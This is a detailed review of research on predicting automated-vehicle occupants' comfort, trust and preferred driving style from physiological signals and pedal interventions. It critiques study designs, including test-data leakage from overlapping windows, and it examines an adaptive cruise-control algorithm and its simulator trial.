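$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the lever's position at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average position. A value of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. On one test participant's ride shown in the paper, the best version reached 0.62 when predicting one time step (a sixtieth of a second) ahead. The model never received earlier lever readings, so it couldn't repeat the last one.

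The car's acceleration had the most weight among the network's inputs from the past few seconds, at 22 per cent, followed by the speed of a car behind at 11.5 per cent and how widely the person's gaze moved at 10.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that combining several kinds of data is best. The weights show which inputs the network used, but not whether they all improved its predictions. Testing that would require retraining the network without the gaze and heart data, and the paper reports no such test.

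This experiment also replayed the same recorded ride for every participant. The team tested the model on 16 new people but on the ride it was trained on, so it could have learned that people dislike a particular lane change 3 km into the ride. The team had excluded nine people who never reported any discomfort. This is understandable when the aim is to model discomfort, but it means the results don't show how often the model would raise false alarms for a passenger who is comfortable throughout.

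Niermann and colleagues' results also support the value of the car's own data. In their models of whole rides, pupil size was the most useful passenger signal, but it ranked seventh overall, behind six measurements of the car and traffic. Adding the passenger's signals did improve the predictions, particularly of how strongly each person would react and when. The car's motion can't explain such differences between people. However, a weakness in their test makes it hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to a new ride.

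### Near-copies in the test data

Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) reported the highest accuracy in this group of studies, 94.42 per cent, for predicting trust. They used *TRUCE-AV*, a public dataset they recorded in a stationary simulator. Their predictions of comfort, from the same people and sensors, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.17. The way they turned rides into examples could explain much of the difference.

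Thirty-one people aged 18 to 66 took two automated rides of 11 to 12 minutes each. They encountered wild animals, an overtaking ambulance, heavy rain and a ball on the road, and heard one funny and one sad podcast. Throughout the rides, they reported discomfort by squeezing a lever. After each event or quiet stretch, they rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a touchscreen, ten times in the first ride and seven in the second. Sensors recorded heart rate and gaze direction, and software calculated seven emotion scores from participants' faces.

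Bhalla and colleagues collected at most 527 trust ratings, up to 17 from each of 31 people. To get a label for every moment, they drew a straight line between successive ratings. If someone rated their trust at 8 and then at 6 70 seconds later, the label halfway between was 7. If a swerving lorry had caused the drop just before the second rating, the labels would show trust falling for a minute before the lorry appeared.

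The team then took a 10-second window of sensor data every 0.1 seconds. Over both rides, that makes about 13,800 windows per person and 430,000 in total, or about 800 for each answer a participant actually gave. Neighbouring windows share 9.9 of their 10 seconds, and their labels are usually identical because an interpolated rating hardly changes in 0.1 seconds.

The team tested the models with fivefold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. The team doesn't report whether all of a person's windows stayed in the same fifth. If the windows were distributed at random, 96 per cent of test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, since each neighbour has a one-in-five chance of being in the test set and both would be there only 4 per cent of the time. The model could then match a test window to its near-copy and repeat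 that label, without having learned anything about trust.

The results suggest that this is what happened, though this is an inference:

| Model | Accuracy for trust |
|---|---|
| Linear models | 21–26% |
| Small neural network | 52% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79% |
| Random forest | 94% |

A nearest-neighbours model copies the labels of the most similar training examples, without describing how signals relate to trust. This works very well when near-copies are available. A random forest can also store fine detail about its training data. Linear models can store much less, and here they were hardly better than guessing. This pattern doesn't prove that people's data were mixed, because some real relationships are also too complicated for linear models.

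The poor results for comfort are another clue. Discomfort readings also barely change in a tenth of a second, so a random forest trained on near-copies of the test readings should have predicted them very well, but its $R^2$ was 0.16. Perhaps the team shuffled the trust data before splitting it but kept the comfort data in order. If so, the two results aren't comparable, and the comfort result is closer to what a new driver could expect. The best comfort model had a typical error of 9.8 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 10.8 for always predicting the average.

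Facial emotion scores contributed most to the random forests for both trust and comfort, while heart rate contributed least to trust. This is surprising because van Elburg and colleagues found that most faces hardly changed. The podcasts may have influenced the scores, since a funny story can make someone smile regardless of how the car is driving. The scores might also reflect small habits of expression that a model could use to recognise a person. Gaze direction went into the models uncorrected, so it could reveal how tall someone was or how they sat.

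Near-copies also help explain a disagreement about personal models. Niermann and colleagues found that one linear model for all passengers had an $R^2$ below 0.2, whereas separate models for each passenger averaged 0.51. Models for one passenger in one kind of situation reached 0.72. They recommend training a model for every passenger, but Kretzschmar and colleagues concluded the opposite.

But Niermann and colleagues chose their test data by picking single time steps at random, and the steps were only a sixtieth of a second apart. Their simple models, with 34 inputs, couldn't memorise individual moments as a random forest might. Even so, each personal model learned from a handful of manoeuvres in one ride and was then tested on other moments from those same manoeuvres. When Kretzschmar and colleagues tested personal models on a later encounter, the advantage disappeared. Personal models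 may still prove better. As Niermann and colleagues point out, a privately owned car could record hundreds of hours from one driver, and its designers could then test it on rides from a different week.

If a car has to work for people it has no data on, its model needs to be tested on people left out of the training data, as in the 2025 Chemnitz study. When a simulator replays the same ride for everyone, researchers would also need to leave part of the route out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may be tested on new people but only on roads it was trained on.

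### Hesitation and distrust

*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people distrust a timid car as well as a reckless one, which matters if distrust is to guide a car's style. At Cranfield University, thirteen young drivers supervised a simulated car as it drove the same route in normal, aggressive and hesitant styles. The hesitant car braked too early, crept forward and stopped for too long. The team recorded the drivers' eye movements and brain activity (through scalp electrodes) and gave them a trust questionnaire after each ride.

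Only the aggressive car reduced trust significantly, although the paper's abstract refers to "different pathways of distrust". Chance alone could easily produce the difference in trust between the hesitant car and normal driving (*p* = 0.77). Discomfort rose by an average of 1.85 points with the aggressive car and 0.27 with the hesitant one. With 13 people, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust. Still, the results fit the earlier concern that a car can be annoyingly slow without the person reporting much distrust or discomfort.

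The aggressive car drove assertively, but it also hit kerbs and overshot corners. Most people would consider these mistakes, so it is unsurprising that participants trusted the car less. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people would react to a competent car that only followed closely and braked late.

The eye movements did differ between the styles:

| | Normal | Aggressive | Hesitant |
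|---|---|---|---|
| Average fixation (ms) | 600 | 658 | 549 |
| Fixations over 400 ms | 115 | 134 | 201 |
| Total time in those fixations (s) | 134 | 166 | 229 |
| Eye jumps across more than 0.3 of the screen's width | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that long fixations in the hesitant car may reflect reduced trust in its decisions. A simpler explanation is that a car that creeps and waits takes longer to cover the same route, which gives people time for more fixations of every kind. The average fixation was shorter than in the normal car. The paper doesn't report counts per minute, which would show which explanation is right. Longer travel time is a less likely explanation for the narrower eye movements in the aggressive car, because they are measured as a proportion rather than a total.

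Frontal brain activity fell in all four frequency bands with both the aggressive and the hesitant car. Li and colleagues link the frontal region to mental workload. Trust fell significantly with only one of these cars, so the drop in activity can't simply be a sign of distrust. Everyone also rode in the normal car first, so fatigue or familiarity with the simulator could have contributed. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they didn't train a model to predict trust.

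Prior information about a car can also change how people react to it. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), participants read about the risks of an automated drive before watching a video of it. Those who read that the risk was high were more physiologically aroused at the start than the other group, and the two groups reacted differently when the car made navigation errors.

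Something similar happened by accident in van Elburg and colleagues' experiment. Before repeating the rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant thought the dynamic car had become more aggressive and was surprised to learn that the ride was the same as before. Either a more cautious style or an accurate account of what the car was going to do might have reassured this person.

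## Measurements in real automated vehicles

A real car might provoke stronger reactions than a fixed simulator, where people don't feel the car brake and can't get hurt. Stronger reactions would make a preference easier to detect. But a real car also shakes electrodes, pushes the body against the seat belt and moves in and out of sunlight, and each of these can hide a reaction or be mistaken for one. Experiments in real vehicles have measured comfort, perceived safety, emotion or awareness, but none seems to have trained a model to predict which driving style a person would choose.

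### One setting at a time

Researchers have few ways to vary a car's driving style with a volunteer on board. *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, which describes a test car fitted with many sensors, mentions experimental automated cars on closed circuits and expert drivers who take a participant along as a passenger. When the expert driver stands in for the automation, the test is called a Wizard of Oz study. This method allows tests on public roads, with the passenger's safety depending on a professional driver rather than on software.

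*Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes a ride in a real automated car with four different events, some of which involved a stop. The team varied settings such as the car's acceleration and its distance from a vehicle in front. They recorded skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements from 20 passengers, who also rated their comfort and anxiety. Because the events were independent of each other, the analysis could link a reaction to a particular setting, which was not possible with Zheng and colleagues' four levels because they changed every setting at once.

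All three bodily responses rose when there was a vehicle ahead, and rose further when it was close. A vehicle ahead also amplified the effects of acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Stops produced stronger responses than events without a stop. A passenger who accepts brisk acceleration on an open road may therefore react to the same acceleration behind a lorry, so designers can't expect one stored acceleration limit per person to suit every situation.

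Skin conductance significantly predicted the passengers' reported comfort and anxiety across 20 people and many events. This is a much weaker result than being able to tell from one reading whether a passenger is uncomfortable. The reading also doesn't show which setting to change, because someone who is tense behind another vehicle might want a longer gap, gentler acceleration or both.

### Sweating on the test track

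The most detailed figures come from a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* (Scharringa, 2025). Scharringa analysed a Siemens experiment in which 32 people aged 18 to 82 rode around a German proving ground. A professional driver using adaptive cruise control stood in for the automation. Each lap had five scenarios: a pedestrian in plain view, roadworks, a pedestrian hidden until late, a car cutting in, and a car to follow. The driver drove the first and third laps calmly and the second and fourth aggressively.

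The two styles were a long way apart:

| | Calm | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the roadworks | 30 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Distance from the roadworks | 20 m | 10 m |
| Maximum acceleration or braking, hidden pedestrian | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Maximum sideways acceleration, hidden pedestrian | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Gap to the car ahead | 40 m at 30 km/h (4.8 s) | 12 m at 50 km/h (0.9 s) |

A sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² is close to the limit of ordinary tyres. Few carmakers would sell a car with anything like the aggressive style, and most drivers would not want to stay nearly five seconds behind the car ahead.

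After most scenarios the car stopped and passengers rated, on five-point scales, how safe they felt in the car, how safe they felt near the pedestrian, roadworks or other vehicle, and how comfortable the car's movement was. Electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance. The more sweat responses a person had during a scenario, the lower the ratings tended to be, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.51. The car's maximum acceleration correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings, at −0.53 to −0.61.

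When Scharringa analysed the calm and aggressive laps separately, nearly all of the significant correlations disappeared. Skin conductance and ratings had both differed between the two styles, but within either style, skin conductance was a poor guide to who was content. This is partly because each half of the data contains fewer rides and less variety. Even so, carmakers already know that most people dislike aggressive driving, and a car on sale would have to detect preferences within a similarly narrow range of driving.

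Scharringa also trained a neural network to tell from 30 seconds of skin conductance whether the driving had been calm or aggressive. It was correct 88.61 per cent of the time for people outside its training data, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Random forests and similar methods were correct 64 to 71 per cent of the time. Van Elburg and colleagues' comparable figure from a moving simulator was 74.3 per cent, but the driving styles in their study probably differed less.

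Scharringa made the network's task easier by standardising each passenger's signal over all four laps, so that every reading was relative to that person's signal across calm and aggressive driving combined. A car with a new owner would have to drive aggressively for a while to obtain the same scale. Scharringa acknowledges this and suggests that a short calm recording might be enough. The thesis also describes skin conductance as a reliable trigger for adjusting style in real time. That claim is too strong, because the network, like van Elburg and colleagues' classifier, only identified the car's driving style, which the car already has on record.

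Brandebusemeyer, in a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center, analysed rides in traffic in which 37 passengers encountered abrupt braking and an unexpected detour. Heart and skin signals reacted to the events, especially the braking. A detour can be at least as annoying as a hard stop, but it involves no jolt. If a slow, timid car irritates passengers in the same way as a detour, bodily signals will show irritation with harsh driving more readily than irritation with timid driving.

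In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), passengers rode in an automated car through busy traffic in a 50 km/h zone, wearing a breathing belt, a smartwatch and a headband that recorded brain activity. Their ten highest breathing rates tended to occur at similar places along the route, which is some evidence that breathing responds to the ride. It also suggests a simpler method, in which the car slows down at junctions where most passengers tense up, without measuring its current passengers.

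### How the car moves and who is driving

A passenger may dislike a ride because of the car's driving style or because a computer is driving, and only the first is a reason to change the style. Two Hungarian experiments by overlapping teams help to distinguish these two causes.

Palatinus, Volosin and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies*, took 38 volunteers along an airport runway in a Tesla Model X. A professional drove first, for two to three minutes, and then the car drove itself over the same route. Electrodes on the scalp recorded alpha waves, which have a frequency of 8 to 12 cycles per second and are strong over parts of the brain that are relatively idle. The researchers compared the power $P$ of these waves over the right and left sides of the forehead:

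$$\text{asymmetry} = \log_{10} P_{\text{right}} - \log_{10} P_{\text{left}}$$

If the power is 12 units on the right and 10 on the left, the asymmetry is 0.08. A higher value means the left side is more active, which psychologists associate with positive feelings and a wish to approach something. They associate a lower value with a wish to withdraw.

Asymmetry was lower when the Tesla drove itself, mainly after the car had turned round at the end of the runway. Multifractal spectrum width, which is larger when small and large eye movements follow more varied patterns, was also clearly lower in self-driving mode. Arousal, estimated from the balance of fast and slow brain waves, did not differ significantly between modes (*p* = 0.08), although the paper's closing summary describes passengers as more aroused in the automated car.

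These results don't show that passengers objected to automation itself. The professional driver always went first, so passengers may have been losing interest by the second run. They also found the Tesla's driving less smooth than the professional's, and the car couldn't complete every manoeuvre.

The later experiment fixed both problems. In *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (2025), Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues drove 41 volunteers around a closed track at up to 60 km/h. About half rode with the human driver first and the rest with the automation first. In self-driving mode, the car replayed a human driver's recorded steering, accelerating and braking, so the two rides felt much the same. Peak accelerations differed by only 0.02 g (about 0.2 m/s²) on average.

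When the movement was matched, the difference in eye movements disappeared but the difference in brain asymmetry remained. This suggests that the eyes had responded to how the Tesla moved, while some of the negative feeling arose because no human was steering, or possibly because the experience was new. A system that mistook such a feeling for dissatisfaction with the driving style would keep adjusting the style without effect.

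However, the effect was small. Who was driving accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in asymmetry, and the result comes from 32 people with four electrodes each. The feeling also may not apply to a driver who is supervising. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, people drove four production cars on real roads, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Cadillac CT6, and their arousal did not differ between Level 2 automation and manual driving.

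Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues also placed a dummy deer and a dummy child beside the route so that the car had to swerve around them. The brain measures didn't change, but the researchers averaged them over long stretches of the ride, about 20 seconds for the deer, so a fright lasting a second or two could easily have been lost. Passengers blinked less around both dummies. Their head movements became more varied, which may reflect a search for information or just the force of the swerve. Eye movements changed only for the deer, perhaps because the child stood on a straight piece of track where passengers had plenty of time to see it.

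Sensor noise made a good deal of the data in these experiments unusable. The 2022 team had to exclude seven of 38 people from the brain analysis and five from the eye analysis. The 2025 study excluded nine and seven of 41, respectively. Zheng and colleagues lost eight of 36 people in a stationary simulator, so data loss is not obviously worse on real roads. Finger electrodes were more reliable. Scharringa lost one person's recordings and six further laps, leaving 118 of 128 laps.

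### Learning from one person, predicting another

Scharringa's network predicted passengers' ratings much less accurately than it predicted the driving style. The accuracies below are for the question about how safe passengers felt during the ride. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the exact rating, from 1 to 5.

| Input | New person | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 30.3% | 58.1% |
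| Car's motion | 39.4% | 53.3% |
| Both | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Always the most common rating | 38.7% | – |

For a new person, predictions from skin conductance were less accurate than the majority baseline, partly because Scharringa added artificial examples of the rare low ratings to the training data so that the network would learn to predict them too. When the five ratings were weighted equally, skin conductance gave 26.6 per cent correct predictions, compared with 20 per cent for the baseline, so the network had learned something from it. The car's motion gave 36.8 per cent on the same measure. Adding skin conductance to the motion data lowered both the exact accuracy and the accuracy within one step of the true rating.

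Scharringa calibrated the general network to a new passenger by retraining only its last layer on a few of that passenger's own rides. Each pair of rides contained the same scenario driven calmly and aggressively. With four pairs, or eight rated scenarios, accuracy from skin conductance almost doubled. The thesis concludes that calibration "robustly unlocks" the full predictive power of the signal.

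The results with motion data suggest that much of the gain came from learning how each passenger used the rating scale, for instance that one person nearly always answers "very safe". The driver repeated the same manoeuvres for everyone, so the car's motion contains almost no information about the individual passenger. Yet calibration raised accuracy with motion data by 14 percentage points on this question and by 21 on the question about nearby people and vehicles, so the network must have learned these rating habits. Some of the improvement with skin conductance probably has the same source. After calibration, predictions from skin conductance were between two and five points more accurate than those from motion data on the three questions, and results varied by more than that between test groups.

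A fairer baseline would always guess each passenger's most common rating in the same eight examples. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the calibrated accuracy, if any, comes from the body measurements. Scharringa also chose four pairs and skin conductance after comparing many combinations on the test data, which somewhat inflates the accuracy reported for that combination.

The largest drop in model performance from one person to another comes from a study of driver awareness, not comfort or preference. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) recorded four men supervising a Toyota Prius on public highways in Spain. The car ran openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system. A wristband measured skin conductance, heart rate, pulse, skin temperature and wrist movement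 in three directions.

The model classified the driver's awareness during each stretch of driving as very low, low, high or very high. These levels are meant to indicate how ready the driver is to take over. A co-pilot directed each driver through 16 scenarios to produce a range of awareness levels. The scenarios combined lane changes, different head positions, eyes on or off the road, hands on or off the wheel, periods of deliberate inattention and an unexpected event.

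The team turned the signals into pictures so that it could reuse a neural network already trained on ordinary images:

1. Take 30 seconds of one signal at four readings a second, which gives 120 readings.
2. Compare every reading with every other and store the differences as a grid of 120 by 120 pixels.
3. Run the grid through the image network, which reduces it to 2,048 numbers.
4. Do the same for all seven signals, and compress the resulting 14,336 numbers to 100.
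5. Train a small network to predict the level of awareness from those 100 numbers.

Models trained and tested on the same driver averaged 92.68 per cent accuracy, but those trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth averaged about 54 per cent. The lengths in this table are estimates from the number of windows, and the last column is calculated from the number of examples at each level.

| Driver | Recording | Driver's own model | Model from the other three | Always the most common level |
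|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 min | 87.5% | 57.6% | 36% |
| 2 | 64 min | 91.8% | 45.2% | 31% |
| 3 | 41 min | 94.9% | 57.1% | 32% |
| 4 | 38 min | 96.5% | 55.1% | 33% |

The personal figures are probably too high, because a new 30-second window began every three seconds and the team split these overlapping windows at random between training and testing. Accuracy in the table also rises as the recordings get shorter, which hints at memorisation, because a short recording has fewer distinct episodes to memorise. A model that was learning how a driver's body reflects awareness should improve with more data. A model could even use skin temperature, which drifts slowly, to estimate when in the session a window came from.

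The lower figure, 54 per cent, is well above the roughly 33 per cent that a model would score by always picking the most common of the four levels, so part of what the models learned did carry over to a new driver. That part may not have been physiological. Three of the seven signals recorded wrist movement, and the co-pilot had told drivers when to take their hands off the wheel, so a model could do fairly well on a new driver by recognising when the arm was at rest.

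Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that bodily signs of awareness are highly individual. Adding other people's data to a driver's own made predictions worse, typically by 5 to 12 percentage points. Training on more drivers didn't reliably improve predictions for a new driver either. The model trained on driver 1 alone was right 63.5 per cent of the time for driver 3, better than the model trained on drivers 1, 2 and 4 together.

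But with only three drivers, a model has little data to distinguish personal reactions, such as sweating heavily when inattentive, from common ones. It could learn the difference from 300 drivers. The experiment shows that a model trained on three drivers transfers badly, but not how much of the loss would remain with a large and varied training group. Zheng and colleagues trained on 21 people at a time and still beat their baseline only narrowly, so adding more people may not fully solve the problem.

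### Road and simulator compared

Several simulator findings also hold in real vehicles. In both settings, the car's motion predicts comfort at least as well as skin conductance does, and adding skin conductance to the motion data improves predictions for a new person little or not at all. People blink less during alarming events, both on the Hungarian track and in Beggiato and colleagues' simulator. Passengers on the proving ground felt safer around pedestrians than around another vehicle, which matches Lee and colleagues' seemingly odd finding that people in a simulator trusted the car more in pedestrian events. This match is only suggestive, because the scenarios with another vehicle also involved harder driving.

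The results differ most on skin conductance. Beggiato and colleagues' wristband barely registered discomfort, whereas Scharringa and Dillen both found clear reactions. Real forces and real risk may explain the difference. But Scharringa also had the advantage of finger electrodes, and the aggressive laps were far more violent than a late approach to a lorry in a stationary simulator. Van Elburg and colleagues also obtained usable skin conductance responses in a moving simulator, so real danger doesn't seem to be essential.

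In van Elburg and colleagues' simulator, a crossing pedestrian doubled the discomfort of dynamic driving. On the proving ground, whether the pedestrian crossed made no significant difference. Passengers there may have trusted the professional driver not to hit a colleague, a reassurance they lacked in the simulator. If so, the real car was less frightening than the simulator, and a simulator could exaggerate some reactions while missing others.

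Age could also skew the results. The youngest passengers on the proving ground, aged 18 to 34, reported the lowest perceived safety and had the strongest sweat responses. Scharringa suggests that they had less driving experience and more reactive nervous systems. Simulator experiments rely heavily on students, so they may show clearer signals than a carmaker would find among typical buyers.

Studies also disagree on whether personal models outperform general ones. Kretzschmar and colleagues found no benefit from personal models in a simulator, while Scharringa found a large benefit in real cars, as did Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues. But neither real-car study tested a personal model on a different day, when the driver might be tired, cold or in a worse mood.

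Many of Scharringa's passengers gave high ratings, and some felt "very comfortable" or "very safe" even in the aggressive laps. Scharringa raises the possibility that they were being polite. They may equally have enjoyed the ride, and a system that infers preferred style would need to recognise people who do. Their sweat responses can't show whether they enjoyed it, because excitement and fear both produce them. At the end, passengers said whether they would adopt an automated car with the calm style, the aggressive style, both or neither. Those who would accept only the calm style, or neither, had given lower ratings throughout. The adoption answers are the closest measure of preferred style in these experiments, but Scharringa did not train a model to predict them.

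Another limitation is that none of the real-car studies both varied the driving style and gave participants controls. Dillen and Scharringa varied the style, but their participants were passengers without controls. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues studied drivers supervising a Level 2 car, but the style stayed the same and a co-pilot told the drivers what to do with their hands and eyes. All four drivers were approved operators who already knew the software, so they may have been calmer than a new owner would be when the car brakes late.

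## Learning from pedal presses and takeovers

A driver supervising an automated car can correct it by pressing a pedal or changing the set speed. Unlike a widened pupil or a sweating palm, such an intervention is deliberate and shows which way the driver wants the car to change. The reason for it is hard to infer, since someone who brakes for a child in the road may have no complaint about the car's style.

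### What 17 commuters corrected

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had drivers dictate into a phone why they intervened, after every intervention. The drivers were Porsche employees who commuted for a week in a Cayenne or a 911, using a cruise control that was already on sale. It sets the speed from maps, road signs and the vehicle ahead, and slows down for bends and roundabouts. The driver steers, so it is a Level 1 system.

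The team had usable data from 17 of the 26 drivers. These drivers covered 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 per cent of interventions were due to personal preference. Another 27.7 per cent dealt with traffic situations the system doesn't handle, such as red lights and give-way junctions, and 12.3 per cent corrected wrong map or sensor data.

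About a quarter of all interventions changed the speed on a straight road. Only about 1 per cent concerned how the car followed another vehicle, although most research on personalised cruise control focuses on this. But the team didn't count changes to the following-distance setting, so the figure may understate how much drivers care about the gap.

In the doctoral thesis *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) analysed the same recordings further. In 86 per cent of the interventions based on preference, the driver pressed the accelerator or raised the set speed. Most people in the rating experiments preferred a cautious car, but the two results may be compatible, because an intervention is relative to what the car is already doing and this car was cautious about speed. It kept to the limit and sped up only after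 passing a sign with a higher one. The drivers also knew their route, and as employees of a sports car maker they may not be typical.

The controls may also have biased the result, because asking for less speed took more effort than asking for more. The system resumed by itself after the driver pressed the accelerator, but the driver had to switch it back on after braking.

A driver can want more speed without wanting a more assertive style. In written comments, drivers called the car's speed and timing too defensive but its acceleration and braking rather strong. One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two lower speed limits, and explained that it should have braked later and more smoothly.

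Roughly a fifth of all interventions took the car above the speed limit on a straight road, so a car that learns to match its driver's preferences will learn to speed unless its maker prevents it.

### Interventions and satisfaction

Researchers such as Ma and Zhang had already used takeovers as a sign of dissatisfaction, but Schwager and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the link. At the end of the week, they asked drivers how satisfied they were with the system. The thesis compares the answers with how often each driver intervened:

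| Interventions per minute | Rank correlation with satisfaction | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.60 | 0.011 |
| Personal preference | −0.59 | 0.012 |
| Traffic the system doesn't handle | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| Wrong map or sensor data | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Drivers who often corrected the car's style were less satisfied. The team suggests that people are more forgiving in situations the system wasn't designed to handle. That is plausible, but the study had only 17 drivers, so the difference between −0.59 and −0.32 could well be due to chance.

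The correlation doesn't show that intervening less would make drivers happier, though all 17 said it would. A carmaker could reduce interventions by making the pedals stiffer, without making anyone more satisfied. To test the link, researchers have to change how the car drives and see whether satisfaction rises.

### The same place every morning

For each place on a commute, Schwager calculated an intervention rate, which is the share of passes on which the driver intervened out of those on which they could have done so. These are the rates for all drivers together, counting only interventions based on preference:

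| Place | Wanted more speed | Wanted less speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| Higher speed limit ahead | 27.0% | 0% |
| Lower speed limit ahead | 19.7% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 66.3% | 1.4% |
| Curve | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Turn | 17.8% | 12.3% |

No single change would suit every driver, except perhaps at roundabouts. Changing each driver's general settings wouldn't work well either. Only four drivers intervened in the same direction on at least 90 per cent of passes through any type of place, and all four did so at roundabouts.

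Drivers were more consistent at individual places. On the commute, one driver accelerated early for a higher speed limit at only one sign, but did so there every time. The recordings don't show why. Perhaps the driver could see a clear road beyond the sign, or had impatient traffic behind. Drivers often complained that the car slowed so early for lower limits that they felt like an obstacle to others.

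Schwager's thesis examined 1,185 combinations of a driver and a place, each with at least three usable passes. In 29 per cent of them, the driver intervened on at least two thirds of passes, which was classed as consistent and as needing a change. In 59 per cent, the driver intervened on a quarter of passes or fewer, which was classed as needing no change. The other 12 per cent were too inconsistent to tell. Of the 1,500 preference interventions at these places, 84 per cent happened where the driver was consistent, so Schwager estimates that adjusting the speed there could remove up to 84 per cent of them.

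That estimate is generous, because with so few passes a driver can look consistent by luck. Suppose someone presses the accelerator on a random half of passes. Over three passes of a place, they have a 50 per cent chance of pressing at least twice, which counts as consistent, and on average 75 per cent of their presses would fall in consistent places. But they would also be inconsistent at 37.5 per cent of places, about three times the share in the real data. The habits therefore seem real, even if 84 per cent overstates how much a car could gain from them.

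### Turning a press into a new speed plan

Schwager and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm that changes the car's planned speed only where the driver has intervened. It doesn't just replay what the driver did, because people react late and then tend to overcorrect.

The algorithm first stretches the intervention backwards, to cover the stretch of road where the car was already doing something the driver disliked. If the driver pressed the pedal from position $d_0$ to position $d_n$, each position $d_i$ in between moves to

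$$d_i' = d_i - \alpha\,(d_n - d_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is the stretch factor, which the team set at 0.5. For example, suppose a driver presses the accelerator from 100 m to 160 m along a road. The start moves to 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 70 m, the point at 130 m moves to 115 m, and the end stays at 160 m. The start can move back by no more than three seconds of driving, so that a long press doesn't overwrite too much of the road before it. Near sharp bends, the algorithm stretches less for safety.

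Moving the start creates a jump in speed. Suppose the car was slowing for a bend, doing 80 km/h at 70 m and 70 km/h at 100 m, where the driver pressed. After the stretch, the driver's 70 km/h sits at the 70 m point, where the car was really doing 80. The algorithm therefore adds the difference, $\Delta v$, at the new start and fades it out towards the end:

$$v_i' = v_i + \Delta v\left(1-\frac{d_i'-d_0'}{d_n'-d_0'}\right)$$

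Here $\Delta v$ is 10 km/h, and the new starting speed is 80 km/h. If the driver was doing 73 km/h at the original 130 m point, that point now lies halfway along the stretched section, so its speed rises by half of $\Delta v$, to 78 km/h. The speed at the end stays the same.

Finally, the algorithm averages the driver's adjusted speed with the car's own plan, to allow for overcorrection:

$$v_{\text{mean}}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{plan}}(d)+v_{\text{driver}}'(d)}{2}$$

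With invented speeds for the rest of the example, the result looks like this:

| Position | Car's plan (km/h) | Driver's adjusted speed (km/h) | New plan (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 115 m | 66 | 78 | 72 |
| 160 m | 60 | 76 | 68 |

A filter then smooths the curve, and the car uses it as the plan for the next drive. If the driver intervenes again, the process repeats. Someone who always accelerates to 80 km/h where the original plan was 60 would get 70 on the next drive, then 75, then 77.5, halving the remaining difference each time. Many people would probably stop pressing the pedal before the car reached their ideal speed, because the difference had become too small to bother with.

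The car copies changes to the set speed without averaging them. If the driver makes a change soon after a new speed limit begins, the car applies it to the whole section with that limit.

### The trial with 43 drivers

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving simulator. Participants took two practice drives on a winding 4.5 km country road, then drove it three times with the ordinary system and three times with the adaptive one. They could intervene on the first two drives of each set, then experienced the result on the third without intervening and rated the system from 1 to 5.

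| | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time pressing a pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a newly changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Thirty-four participants rated the adaptive system higher for general satisfaction, and six rated it lower. Satisfaction with the drive is closer to preferred style than trust or perceived risk is. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' participants, these people also rode in a car that had acted on its inferences about them.

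The way the team counted set-speed changes makes the fall in intervention time look larger than it was. If a driver raised the set speed by 5 km/h in the ordinary system, all the time driven at that setting counted as intervention. Once the adaptive system had learned to add the 5 km/h itself, that time no longer counted. A cruise control that only remembered the last set speed at each place would have achieved much of the same reduction. Pedal time is a better test of the three equations, and it fell by almost half.

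Everyone drove the ordinary system first because the adaptive one had to learn from those drives. Participants had therefore driven the road five times before they tried the adaptive system, and familiarity could have improved their ratings. It's less obvious that familiarity would reduce interventions, because drivers on the real commutes intervened less on their first drive than on later ones. A control group that used the ordinary system for all six drives would have shown whether familiarity had either effect.

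The trial also didn't compare the adaptive system with one that drove faster for everyone. If most participants wanted more speed, as the commuters did, a single faster plan might have pleased them nearly as much. The results show that people liked the adapted car better than a rather stiff original, but not how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

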